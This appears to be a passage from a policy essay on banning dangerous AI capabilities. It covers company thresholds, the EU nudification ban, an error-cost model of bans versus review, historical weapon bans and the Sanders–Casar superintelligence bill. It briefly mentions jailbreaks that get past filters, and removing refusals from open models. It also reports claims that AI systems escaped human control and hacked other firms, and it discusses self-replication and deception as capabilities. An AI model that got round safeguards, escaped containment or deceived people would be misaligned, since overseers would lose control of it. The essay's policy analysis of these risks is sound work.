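On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the arrangement is in practice a licensing system.

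The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a particular model quickly when it already has the legal power. The EU, by comparison, needed about eleven months to add two entries to Article 5 and bring them into force after users of X's Grok tool made sexualised images of real women with picture-editing features that X added in late December 2025. But the American scheme gives companies much less warning of what they may not do. As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Developers therefore cannot look up the limits, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the same limits to every company.

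### Company thresholds as self-imposed bans

The most specific conditional bans on dangerous capabilities come from AI developers themselves. Several leading developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards or a halt. They usually promise not to release a model that can do X unless safeguards Y are in place.

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would stop developing any model whose risk after safeguards was still Critical, the highest level. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, keeping two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion.

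Under the 2025 text, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls sufficient for that level. A model reaches Critical cyber capability if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

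OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no defenders were active and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

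OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the public can use it despite the Critical rating. This does not necessarily break the 2025 promise, which let development resume once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so its result confirms the dangerous ability but does not show whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's conditional ban depends on that adequacy, which OpenAI itself judges, whereas a capability ban would have applied because of the ability alone.

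Companies can also change their commitments. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider delay mainly when it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful developers.

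That argument has some force, and it supports legislation, because a law that binds every developer removes the fear of being the only one to stop. California's SB 53 is a small step toward such a law, since a large developer can be fined for violating its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid a fine by withdrawing a commitment to halt before breaking it.

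### The ban on nudification systems

The EU's 2026 additions to Article 5 put a conditional ban into binding law. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

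A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden output. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse, but only when the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

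The first situation is an ordinary ban on a product, and the second is the conditional ban. The preamble to the European Union regulation states that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images of this kind. The safeguard condition for the new entries is part of the law itself. For the older entries, the expectation of safeguards appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) summarises.

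National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. This would help if lawmakers added a frontier capability to Article 5, since the body that evaluates the largest models would also oversee the products built on them.

### A general-purpose image model under the ban

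Suppose a company sells advertisers and hobbyists access to an image model on its website. Customers can describe a picture or upload a photograph and ask for changes.

An authority would first consider the model's intended purpose. Nothing in the company's advertising or design suggests that it built the model to undress people, so the first part of the ban does not apply. That part would cover an app with an "undress" button. A service built to make intimate images of consenting adults could remain lawful, but only if it had a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

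The authority would next ask whether the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible. Testers could upload clothed photographs of adult volunteers and ask 1,000 times in plain words for nude versions. If the model without its filters complied 600 times, the output would clearly be reproducible. If it complied once and nobody could make it happen again, the output would probably not count. It also would not count if users first had to retrain the model on thousands of new images.

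A model that reaches this point is still lawful if its safeguards are good enough. The preamble suggests several, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Suppose the company adds them all, and plain requests now succeed 5 times in 1,000 and cleverly reworded ones 60 times. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. A rate of 60 would look poor if competitors' models allowed only 10. If they allowed 100, the company would have a strong case that its safeguards match the state of the art, but a regulator could still find that 60 was too many.

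Finally, the company has to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. If users report that the filter lets through requests phrased as medical questions, a company that runs the model on its own website can fix the filter within days. A company that ignores such reports could break the ban even if its filters were among the best at launch.

The rule for users is simpler. A customer who bypasses the filters to make a nude image of a colleague has used the system for a forbidden purpose, whether or not the company complied, but a customer who gets a nude image by accident has not. Stanciuc describes the ban as covering anyone who uses an app for this purpose. However, the AI Act's duties do not apply to purely personal use, so a private individual's legal position will probably depend on whether national law makes the conduct a crime.

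Downloadable models are harder to fit into the test. If a developer publishes a model with a filter that anyone can switch off by deleting a line of code, a regulator could reasonably say that no significant modification is needed. According to Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, the ban can cover someone who adapts a lawful open model to undress people and supplies the result as a finished system, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who only distributes the original model file. Under the preamble, corrective measures must be reasonable for the way a system was released, which helps open developers but also means that less can be done about their models once a gap appears.

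### What counts as reasonable

When the bans were still drafts, Seck and Maier welcomed the condition about safeguards, because no technical measure can prevent every forbidden image. But they objected that it was unclear from the drafts which measures would be sufficient, so providers might interpret the requirement differently. They wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in enough detail for independent experts to check.

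The final preamble partly addresses this criticism by listing measures and referring to the state of the art, but it gives no failure rate or test protocol and does not require providers to publish evidence. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission issued draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final. In this case they may have been able to guess what was required well enough, since they have filtered sexual images for years.

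Other critics worry that the ban reaches too far. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, argued in April that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when a third party jailbreaks their system. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, took a similar view of general-purpose systems and warned that companies might block lawful material, such as sexual health information, to be safe. Under the final wording, a successful jailbreak is not a breach if the safeguards were adequate, which is most of what these critics asked for on jailbreaks. Excessive filtering remains likely, because a fine of 7 percent of turnover gives companies a strong reason to block borderline images and the AI Act has no comparable penalty for blocking too many.

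The ban also misses some harmful images. Seck and Maier observe that many of the images X's Grok tool made of real women showed them in bikinis, and the final text does not cover realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden. Lawmakers accepted this gap when they chose a boundary that a filter can check.

### The same clause for a frontier capability

The structure of this ban could be attractive for capabilities that come bundled with useful ones. A version for biological weapons might read:

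> No company may place on the market an AI system that gives people substantial help in making a pandemic pathogen if (i) the system is intended for that purpose, or (ii) such help is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such help and correct misuse.

The first part would rarely apply. Undressing apps exist because people openly pay for them, but hardly any company would advertise a system for making pandemics. Almost every case would fall under the second part, where wording that works for images would cause problems.

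Testing whether an output is "reproducible" is easy when the output is a picture, because a tester can see within seconds whether the model produced it. Help with a pathogen is harder to test. It may be spread over fifty answers that look harmless individually, and an authority cannot lawfully follow the instructions to find out whether they work. The authority would have to rely on experts' estimates or on safer substitute tasks.

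The words "sufficiently reduce" are also less reassuring for pandemic pathogens than for intimate images. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times then has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, since 0.999<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.37. One successful attempt to make an intimate image seriously wrongs one victim, while one successful attempt to get help with a pathogen could, in the wrong hands, cause the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent. Monitoring accounts for repeated attempts would help, but the acceptable failure rate would still have to be far lower for pathogens than for images.

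The duty to correct misuse depends on providers having time to learn from mistakes. Victims of nudification can report an image, and the provider can fix its filter before it handles many more requests. But a provider might not hear about a successful biological attack until people fell ill. The clause is better suited to manipulation than to biological attacks because each incident of manipulation usually does limited harm, although people who have been manipulated may not know they have anything to report.

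The state of the art would be a weak guide if no company had good safeguards. The preamble also requires that the measures demonstrably work, so matching the best competitor is not enough. A regulator who took this seriously would have to refuse every model with a capability that nobody can control, and the conditional ban would in effect be a capability ban until safeguards improved. That may be the right result, but companies would fight hard for a reading that made industry practice sufficient.

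Open models would be the hardest case. Outsiders can often train the refusals out of a downloadable model with modest effort, and a court would have to decide whether doing so is a "significant technical modification". If it is, developers could lawfully publish dangerous models with removable safeguards; otherwise, few could publish any model with the underlying ability.

The clause has a different fault when applied to autonomous self-replication. It takes effect when a company places a system on the market, but a model could copy itself to outside computers while its developer was still testing it. This might also happen without any misuse by a user. A clause for this capability would have to cover training and internal use. It would also have to depend on containment measures, such as network restrictions and limits on the credentials an agent can use, whereas the nudification ban depends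 on output filters.

Lawmakers could fix some of these faults by replacing "reasonable" with a maximum failure rate, extending the ban to internal use, and requiring proof of the safeguards before anyone runs the model. But if an authority had to accept that proof first, the conditional ban would become a licensing system.

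## When a flat ban is better than graduated obligations

Under graduated obligations or a licensing system, somebody judges each case. A flat ban removes that step and forbids harmless cases along with harmful ones. The argument for accepting this loss has four premises:

- The harm would be catastrophic or irreversible.
- The forbidden thing has little lawful value.
- Lawmakers can state the line clearly, and somebody can check whether people keep to it.
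- Case-by-case review would miss too many of the dangerous cases.

American antitrust law offers useful evidence because courts have been choosing between the two approaches for more than a century. As written, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every agreement that restrains trade. Since 1911 courts have read it to forbid only unreasonable agreements, and they usually weigh all the circumstances, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few practices, such as price fixing by competitors, as illegal per se, which means evidence of good effects is no defence.

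### Catastrophic or irreversible harm

Regulators can usually correct their mistakes. If a new ladder turns out to be unsafe, they can order a recall and tighten the standard. But they can't undo a pandemic or retrieve every copy of a model file that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government can lift a ban later, but it may be unable to reverse the effects of allowing a capability, so waiting has some value when the facts are uncertain. Governments accepted a version of this reasoning in the Rio Declaration of 1992, when they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

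A large enough potential harm seems to justify banning almost anything that makes it more likely. University microbiology courses slightly raise the chance that somebody will make a pathogen, yet hardly anyone wants to close them. Bans can also do irreversible harm, for example by delaying a vaccine. Supporters of a ban should therefore at least describe a plausible chain of events that leads to the harm, and support the main steps with test results or past cases. Lawmakers could then act before a disaster without relying on speculation alone.

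The relative harm of wrongly banning and wrongly allowing conduct also differs between fields. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should worry more about condemning harmless conduct (false positives) than about allowing harmful conduct (false negatives), because markets tend to correct a monopoly that a court wrongly tolerates, while a mistaken ruling can last for decades. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, replies that conservative antitrust scholars exaggerate false positives and play down false negatives. Even if Easterbrook is right about monopolies, his reasoning does not apply to a pandemic, because markets will not correct one.

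### Little lawful value

In *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved per se rules for practices with a "pernicious effect on competition and lack of any redeeming virtue". The railway had sold or leased millions of acres, and many of its contracts required the owners and tenants to ship their goods on its trains whenever its rates matched its competitors'. The Court saw no benefit in this for the buyers and ruled against the railway without investigating how much harm the condition had done.

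Courts can be wrong when they decide that a practice has no redeeming virtue. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court, relying on a treatise from 1628, made it illegal per se for a manufacturer to agree minimum prices with its retailers. Almost a century later Leegin, a maker of belts and accessories, stopped supplying a Texas shop that had marked down its whole line by 20 percent. The shop sued, and the trial court refused to hear Leegin's economic expert because any benefits of the policy were irrelevant under the per se rule. By then economists had found that minimum prices can help consumers, for instance by letting shops earn enough to train staff and demonstrate products. In *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to replace the per se ban with the rule of reason.

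Most AI capabilities have some benefit, but supporters of a ban can argue that only the benefits lost through the ban should count against it. Vaccine researchers, for example, lose little from a ban on releasing a virus-design model to the public if they may still use it in an approved laboratory. Narrow wording reduces the loss further, provided that developers can remove the dangerous ability without damaging the useful ones.

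### A line that people can state and check

Kaplow points out that people follow a rule more closely than a standard when they can easily work out how the rule applies to their plans. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would rather know beforehand whether the result will be lawful than find out in court afterwards.

Clear lines also help rivals settle on limits without negotiating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) concludes that enemies who limit a war this way need limits that differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree. His main example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. A limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" needed no explanation. Similarly, an army that retreats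 to a river can make it clear that it will stand there, but if it retreats a little further, neither side knows where it will stop.

"No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" is a line of this type, but "No AI system may be too persuasive" is not, because persuasiveness, like most capabilities, is a matter of degree. But Schelling also noticed that negotiators are drawn to round numbers. During the Second World War, countries contributing to an international relief agency considered many formulas and settled on exactly 1 percent of gross national product. The AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations might hold for the same reason, although nothing special happens to a model at that point.

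Keeping a prohibition simple can mean refusing real benefits. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and a 1970s proposal to produce clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms control experts dismissed the electricity proposal without argument. Useful explosions would have accustomed people to nuclear explosions, and so weakened the taboo against nuclear weapons.

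People who dislike a line may also try to cross it where little is at stake, to weaken it for when they need to cross it later. John Foster Dulles, who became American secretary of state in 1953, wanted to "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. Schelling cites evidence that Dulles saw the siege of French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam partly as a chance to make using nuclear weapons acceptable. An AI company could do the same by asking for an exemption for an obviously harmless product.

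The nuclear taboo developed over decades of restraint after two cities had been destroyed, and an AI ban would start without that history. Rivals who can negotiate and inspect can also agree on numerical thresholds, as they did with the tonnages in the chemical weapons treaty. Schelling's argument is therefore strongest for an AI agreement between the United States and China that neither can fully verify, and it matters less for a national law with a competent regulator.

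### Unreliable review

In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court condemned a scheme in which a foundation of about 1,750 doctors set maximum fees for patients on certain insurance plans. The doctors said the scheme saved patients and insurers millions of dollars, and the state said it raised fees. The Court did not decide who was right. It explained that full inquiries are expensive, that judges often lack the expertise to predict a practice's effects, and that the outcome of one case gives little guidance for the next. A court may skip the inquiry once experience lets it predict that the practice would be condemned. The Court accepted that this would strike down some reasonable agreements.

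Reviewers of advanced AI depend on evidence from the company under review, and a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will push hard for approval. A flat ban gives the company less to argue about. A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" in an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

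But if reviewers cannot tell dangerous projects from safe ones, they may not be able to recognise a breach of the ban either. Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by basing the ban on something easier to observe than danger, such as whether a company trained its model on a particular kind of data. However, the ban will then cover more harmless projects.

The antitrust precedent also supports some arguments against AI bans. In *Leegin*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a per se rule is appropriate only after courts have had considerable experience with a practice, and nobody has experience with AI catastrophes. *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy* opposes per se rules for product and business innovation, which would include most new AI capabilities. It also opposes having generalist judges weigh the latest economic theory in every case, and instead proposes simple rules based on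 what economists already know.

Requiring long experience before imposing a flat ban makes sense for price agreements, because courts see many of them and society can survive the courts' mistakes. It makes less sense for a harm that society may be able to suffer only once. Laboratory tests and near misses can provide some experience in advance, but not enough to show how often review would fail.

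Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. The researchers were divided on red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. Some of those sceptical of red lines wanted compulsory reporting and monitoring so that governments could decide as the technology developed. This approach is good only if governments would learn of a danger early enough to act before it caused a disaster.

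### A model of the two kinds of error

A simple calculation shows how the four premises interact. Suppose companies propose many projects of one type, such as AI tools for designing viruses, and a government must either ban them all or review each one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of projects that are dangerous | 0.02 |
| *H* | Harm done by a dangerous project that goes ahead | To be found |
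| *B* | Benefit of a safe project that goes ahead | 100 |
| *m* | Share of dangerous projects that review misses | 0.2 |
| *f* | Share of safe projects that review wrongly blocks | 0.1 |
| *c* | Cost of reviewing one project | 1 |

Of 1,000 projects, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. Review misses 4 of the dangerous ones, which together do harm of 4*H*. It blocks 98 of the safe ones and lets 882 go ahead, for a benefit of 88,200. The reviews cost 1,000, so the overall result is 87,200 − 4*H*. If everyone obeys the ban, no project goes ahead and the result is zero. The ban is better when 4*H* exceeds 87,200, which means that *H* must exceed 21,800. The general condition, per project, is

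*pmH* + *c* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B*

The left side is the cost of review to society, from missed dangers and the reviewing itself. The right side is the benefit from the safe projects approved under review. If one unit is €1 million, a safe project is worth €100 million, and the ban is better only if the harm exceeds €21.8 billion. A severe pandemic would cost far more than that. With a harm of €10 trillion, the ban would be better even if only one project in 22,000 were dangerous.

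That result depends on everyone obeying the ban. Let *e* be the share of projects that continue in secret under a ban but would have come forward for review. If *e* is 0.1, the ban drives 100 of the 1,000 projects out of sight, 2 of them dangerous and 98 safe. The result of the ban is now 9,800 − 2*H*, compared with 87,200 − 4*H* for review, so *H* must exceed 38,700. The condition becomes

*pH*(*m* − *e*) + *c* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *e* − *f*)*B*

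If *e* rises to 0.2, 4 dangerous projects go ahead under the ban, the same number that review would miss. The harm is then equal under both policies, and review is better because it lets more safe projects through. Greater harm stops being a reason to prefer the ban once *e* reaches *m*, and becomes a reason to prefer review if *e* exceeds *m*.

The next table changes one number at a time from the original example.

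| Change | The ban is better if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 21,800 |
| A safe project is worth 5, not 100 | About 850 |
| Review misses 2 percent of dangerous projects, not 20 percent | 218,000 |
| One project in 500 is dangerous, not one in 50 | About 222,000 |
| A ban drives a tenth of projects out of sight | 38,700 |
| A ban drives a fifth of projects out of sight | No amount is enough |

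Low lawful value and poor review both strengthen the case for a ban, and very great harm can make up for weakness in either. But if nobody can check whether the line has been crossed, *e* is likely to be high, and even very great harm cannot make up for that. A campaign that talks only about the size of the disaster may therefore neglect the premise its case depends on most, which is that the line can be checked.

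### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that safe and dangerous projects are equally likely to go into hiding, but people with bad intentions are probably more willing to defy a ban. If 15 percent of dangerous projects continue in secret but only 5 percent of safe ones do, the harm must exceed 82,300 for a ban to be better, more than twice the figure for equal rates of 10 percent. Hidden projects may also be more dangerous than open ones, since their owners cannot ask outsiders for help or report an accident.

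Enforcing the ban costs nothing in the model, although inspectors and courts cost money. The model also adds up harms as if society could go through four pandemics and be unchanged. If the first catastrophe would also destroy most of the benefits of the safe projects, the case for a ban is stronger than the formula implies.

All the numbers stay fixed, but reviewers can improve with practice. If everyone obeys a ban, reviewers have nothing to practise on, so the review that might eventually replace the ban could remain poor. Other policies, such as a conditional ban or a licensing system, could also do better than either a flat ban or graduated obligations.

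The largest gap is that nobody knows *p*, *m* or *e* for any dangerous AI capability. A government cannot use the model to decide what to do, but people who disagree about a ban can use it to find out whether they disagree about the harm, the quality of review or the likelihood of evasion.

In the model, international competition is a form of evasion. If a national ban makes a developer move abroad, the dangerous project goes ahead and the country loses the benefit and the power to supervise it. The new host country might also have weaker rules. Graduated obligations can drive companies away too, so only the additional departures caused by a ban count against it. A treaty would reduce these departures, as would keeping forbidden models out of the national market wherever their developers are based.

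A ban can also create a false sense of security, because once a practice is illegal, legislators may see less reason to pay for detecting it or preparing for its effects. The biological weapons treaty had no means of detecting the Soviet Union's secret programme, and most of the absolute AI bans that Schwab and colleagues collected also lack a way to detect violations. The best protection is to keep duties to test and report alongside the ban, as the chemical weapons treaty does with its declarations and inspections.

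### Bans made before a technology spreads

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. By 1995 the technology was close to use, and Inter Press Service noted unsubstantiated reports that armies had already used lasers in the Iran–Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia. Cornelio Sommaruga, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged governments to act "before the disaster begins".

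States adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1996), and it came into force on 30 July 1998. The Red Cross press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) described it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover lasers that blind someone incidentally, or lasers aimed at optical equipment, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and guidance systems. It also has no verification system and does not stop states from developing or stockpiling the weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since the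 protocol was adopted, but it required states to give up so little that it is hard to say how much of this restraint it caused.

The same conference was also supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines but did not complete that task, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Armies around the world already owned and used mines, while hardly any had plans that depended on blinding lasers. This suggests that acting early helps, although the laser ban was also much narrower.

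Two earlier bans made in advance failed. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, when balloons were hard to steer and of little military use, governments agreed not to drop explosives from them or similar new craft for five years. When governments renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft had become more promising, and Germany, France and Italy did not sign. Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. The other Hague ban covered projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles.

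The talks on autonomous weapons are held under the same convention as the laser protocol, but it took 13 years to reach the November 2026 decision to start drafting rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant powers can hold up everyone else. The subject is also harder than lasers because autonomy comes in degrees, some air defence systems have long selected targets without waiting for a human, and many armies expect to gain a great deal from more autonomy. During the talks, both sides in the war in Ukraine began using drones that can lock onto a target and complete the attack after losing contact with the operator, so the talks were no longer only about future weapons.

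The laser protocol banned a narrowly defined weapon of little value, and the balloon ban collapsed once what it prohibited became valuable. Banning something early therefore seems to help only while the other conditions for a ban hold. AI leaves less time for an early ban than any of these technologies did, because developers release new generations of models within months.

### GPT-2 and the risk of banning too early

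In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English but is very weak by current standards. The company at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

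If lawmakers had shared OpenAI's fears and banned the release of any model able to write a convincing news article, the ban would have covered GPT-3 in 2020 and practically every chatbot since, including those that people use to write software and translate documents. OpenAI's caution did little harm because the company could reverse it within months. A treaty or statute would have been harder to undo, and the American ban on minimum prices shows how long a mistaken prohibition can last.

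GPT-2 is a weaker argument against bans in general. Its misuse would have been harmful but not catastrophic, its successors had enormous lawful value, nobody could have defined "convincing" precisely, and there was no sign that ordinary review would miss a disaster. None of the four premises for a ban held, so the episode is little evidence against banning a capability that satisfies them all. It does show that capable people can misjudge a new model, and each false alarm makes the next warning less believable.

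The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues saw that red lines are hard to time. One said a red line set too early could hold back useful development, while one set too late would be useless. Another expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Lawmakers can limit the damage from a premature ban by giving it an expiry date. But companies would then have a reason to prepare a forbidden product and lobby against renewal, and the balloon ban came up for renewal just as aircraft were becoming useful. Alternatively, lawmakers can pass the ban in advance and have it take effect only when tests detect the capability in a model. Developers would lose nothing in the meantime, and governments would not have to start years of negotiation after the danger had appeared. How soon the ban took effect after the capability emerged would depend on how quickly and reliably the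 tests could detect it.

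## Defining a forbidden capability and checking for it

Lawmakers have to define a forbidden capability before anyone can test for it. Two members of the US Congress have recently tried to define superintelligence and AI that speeds up AI research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that they had not yet released the full text. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and the text was public by 25 September, when Stan (2026) described it in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

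*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

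The introduced bill seems narrower. As Stan describes it, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The table applies both versions of the first part to five kinds of system.

| System | Summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | Introduced bill: beats humans in most domains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model that only designs viruses | Not covered | Not covered |
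| Leading general-purpose model of late 2026 | Probably covered | Depends on which humans it has to beat |
| AI exactly as able as people in every field | Covered | Not covered |
| AI far better than people at almost everything | Covered | Covered |

The summary's wording would therefore ban human-level AI, which hardly anyone calls superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that roughly matches humans at most intellectual work. If he was right, the ban as summarized would cover a product already on sale.

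Changing "match" to "beat" helps less than it seems to, because AI abilities are uneven and the result depends on which people the model is compared with. Suppose testers compare a model with humans in 20 domains, and it beats the average adult in 16, the average professional in 11 and the best specialists in 4. If a superintelligent model is one that beats humans in most domains, this model would be prohibited under the first two comparisons but not the third.

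Both versions rightly leave out the chess program, which is superhuman only at a harmless game. They also leave out the virus-design model, which could be more dangerous than a chatbot that writes better essays than most people. The definition is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive because it is based on general ability rather than danger.

The words about easy modification stop a company from evading the ban by disabling an ability before a test and restoring it afterwards. But the summary does not indicate which modifications count as easy. Connecting a model to a search engine takes minutes, while retraining it may take weeks. The second part of the definition is even harder to apply, because no authority could safely test whether a system can disempower humanity. An authority would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

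### Precursor traits and the pause

The bill also bans systems with some of these lesser abilities, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article, explains that the term covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of these traits, and the ban covers internal use.

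This list would cover the virus-design model, but it would also cover most capable chatbots, since they can deceive a person when asked to play a bluffing game.

A separate part of the bill would impose a moratorium followed by a licensing system. Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, would pause immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before each public release.

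Reason objects that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, the leading models already have two forbidden traits, which is a serious fault in the drafting. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But if the ban on precursor traits already covered the leading models, the new department would have few of them to license unless developers could first remove the traits.

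The penalties make the vagueness more serious. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reckless violations count as well as deliberate ones. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" would give defence lawyers ample grounds to argue that this one is.

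### The case for the bill and the case against it

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. All three had promised to pause or halt development if their safeguards fell behind, but the bill's sponsors see no meaningful steps to honour those promises. Sanders thinks it irresponsible to let companies build stronger systems when their own leaders admit they don't fully understand the present ones. Casar adds that no other industry sets its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

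*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Sanders answers the objection that China would carry on alone by pointing to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

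The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, favours an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. But his *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI as too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people. He wrote on the day of the announcement, so he was responding to the summary, not the full text.

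Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they could control them. Unlike a permanent ban, this licensing requirement gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards. But somebody would still have to measure programming, hacking and autonomy, because Aguirre would leave developers free to build tools well below the current frontier in all three.

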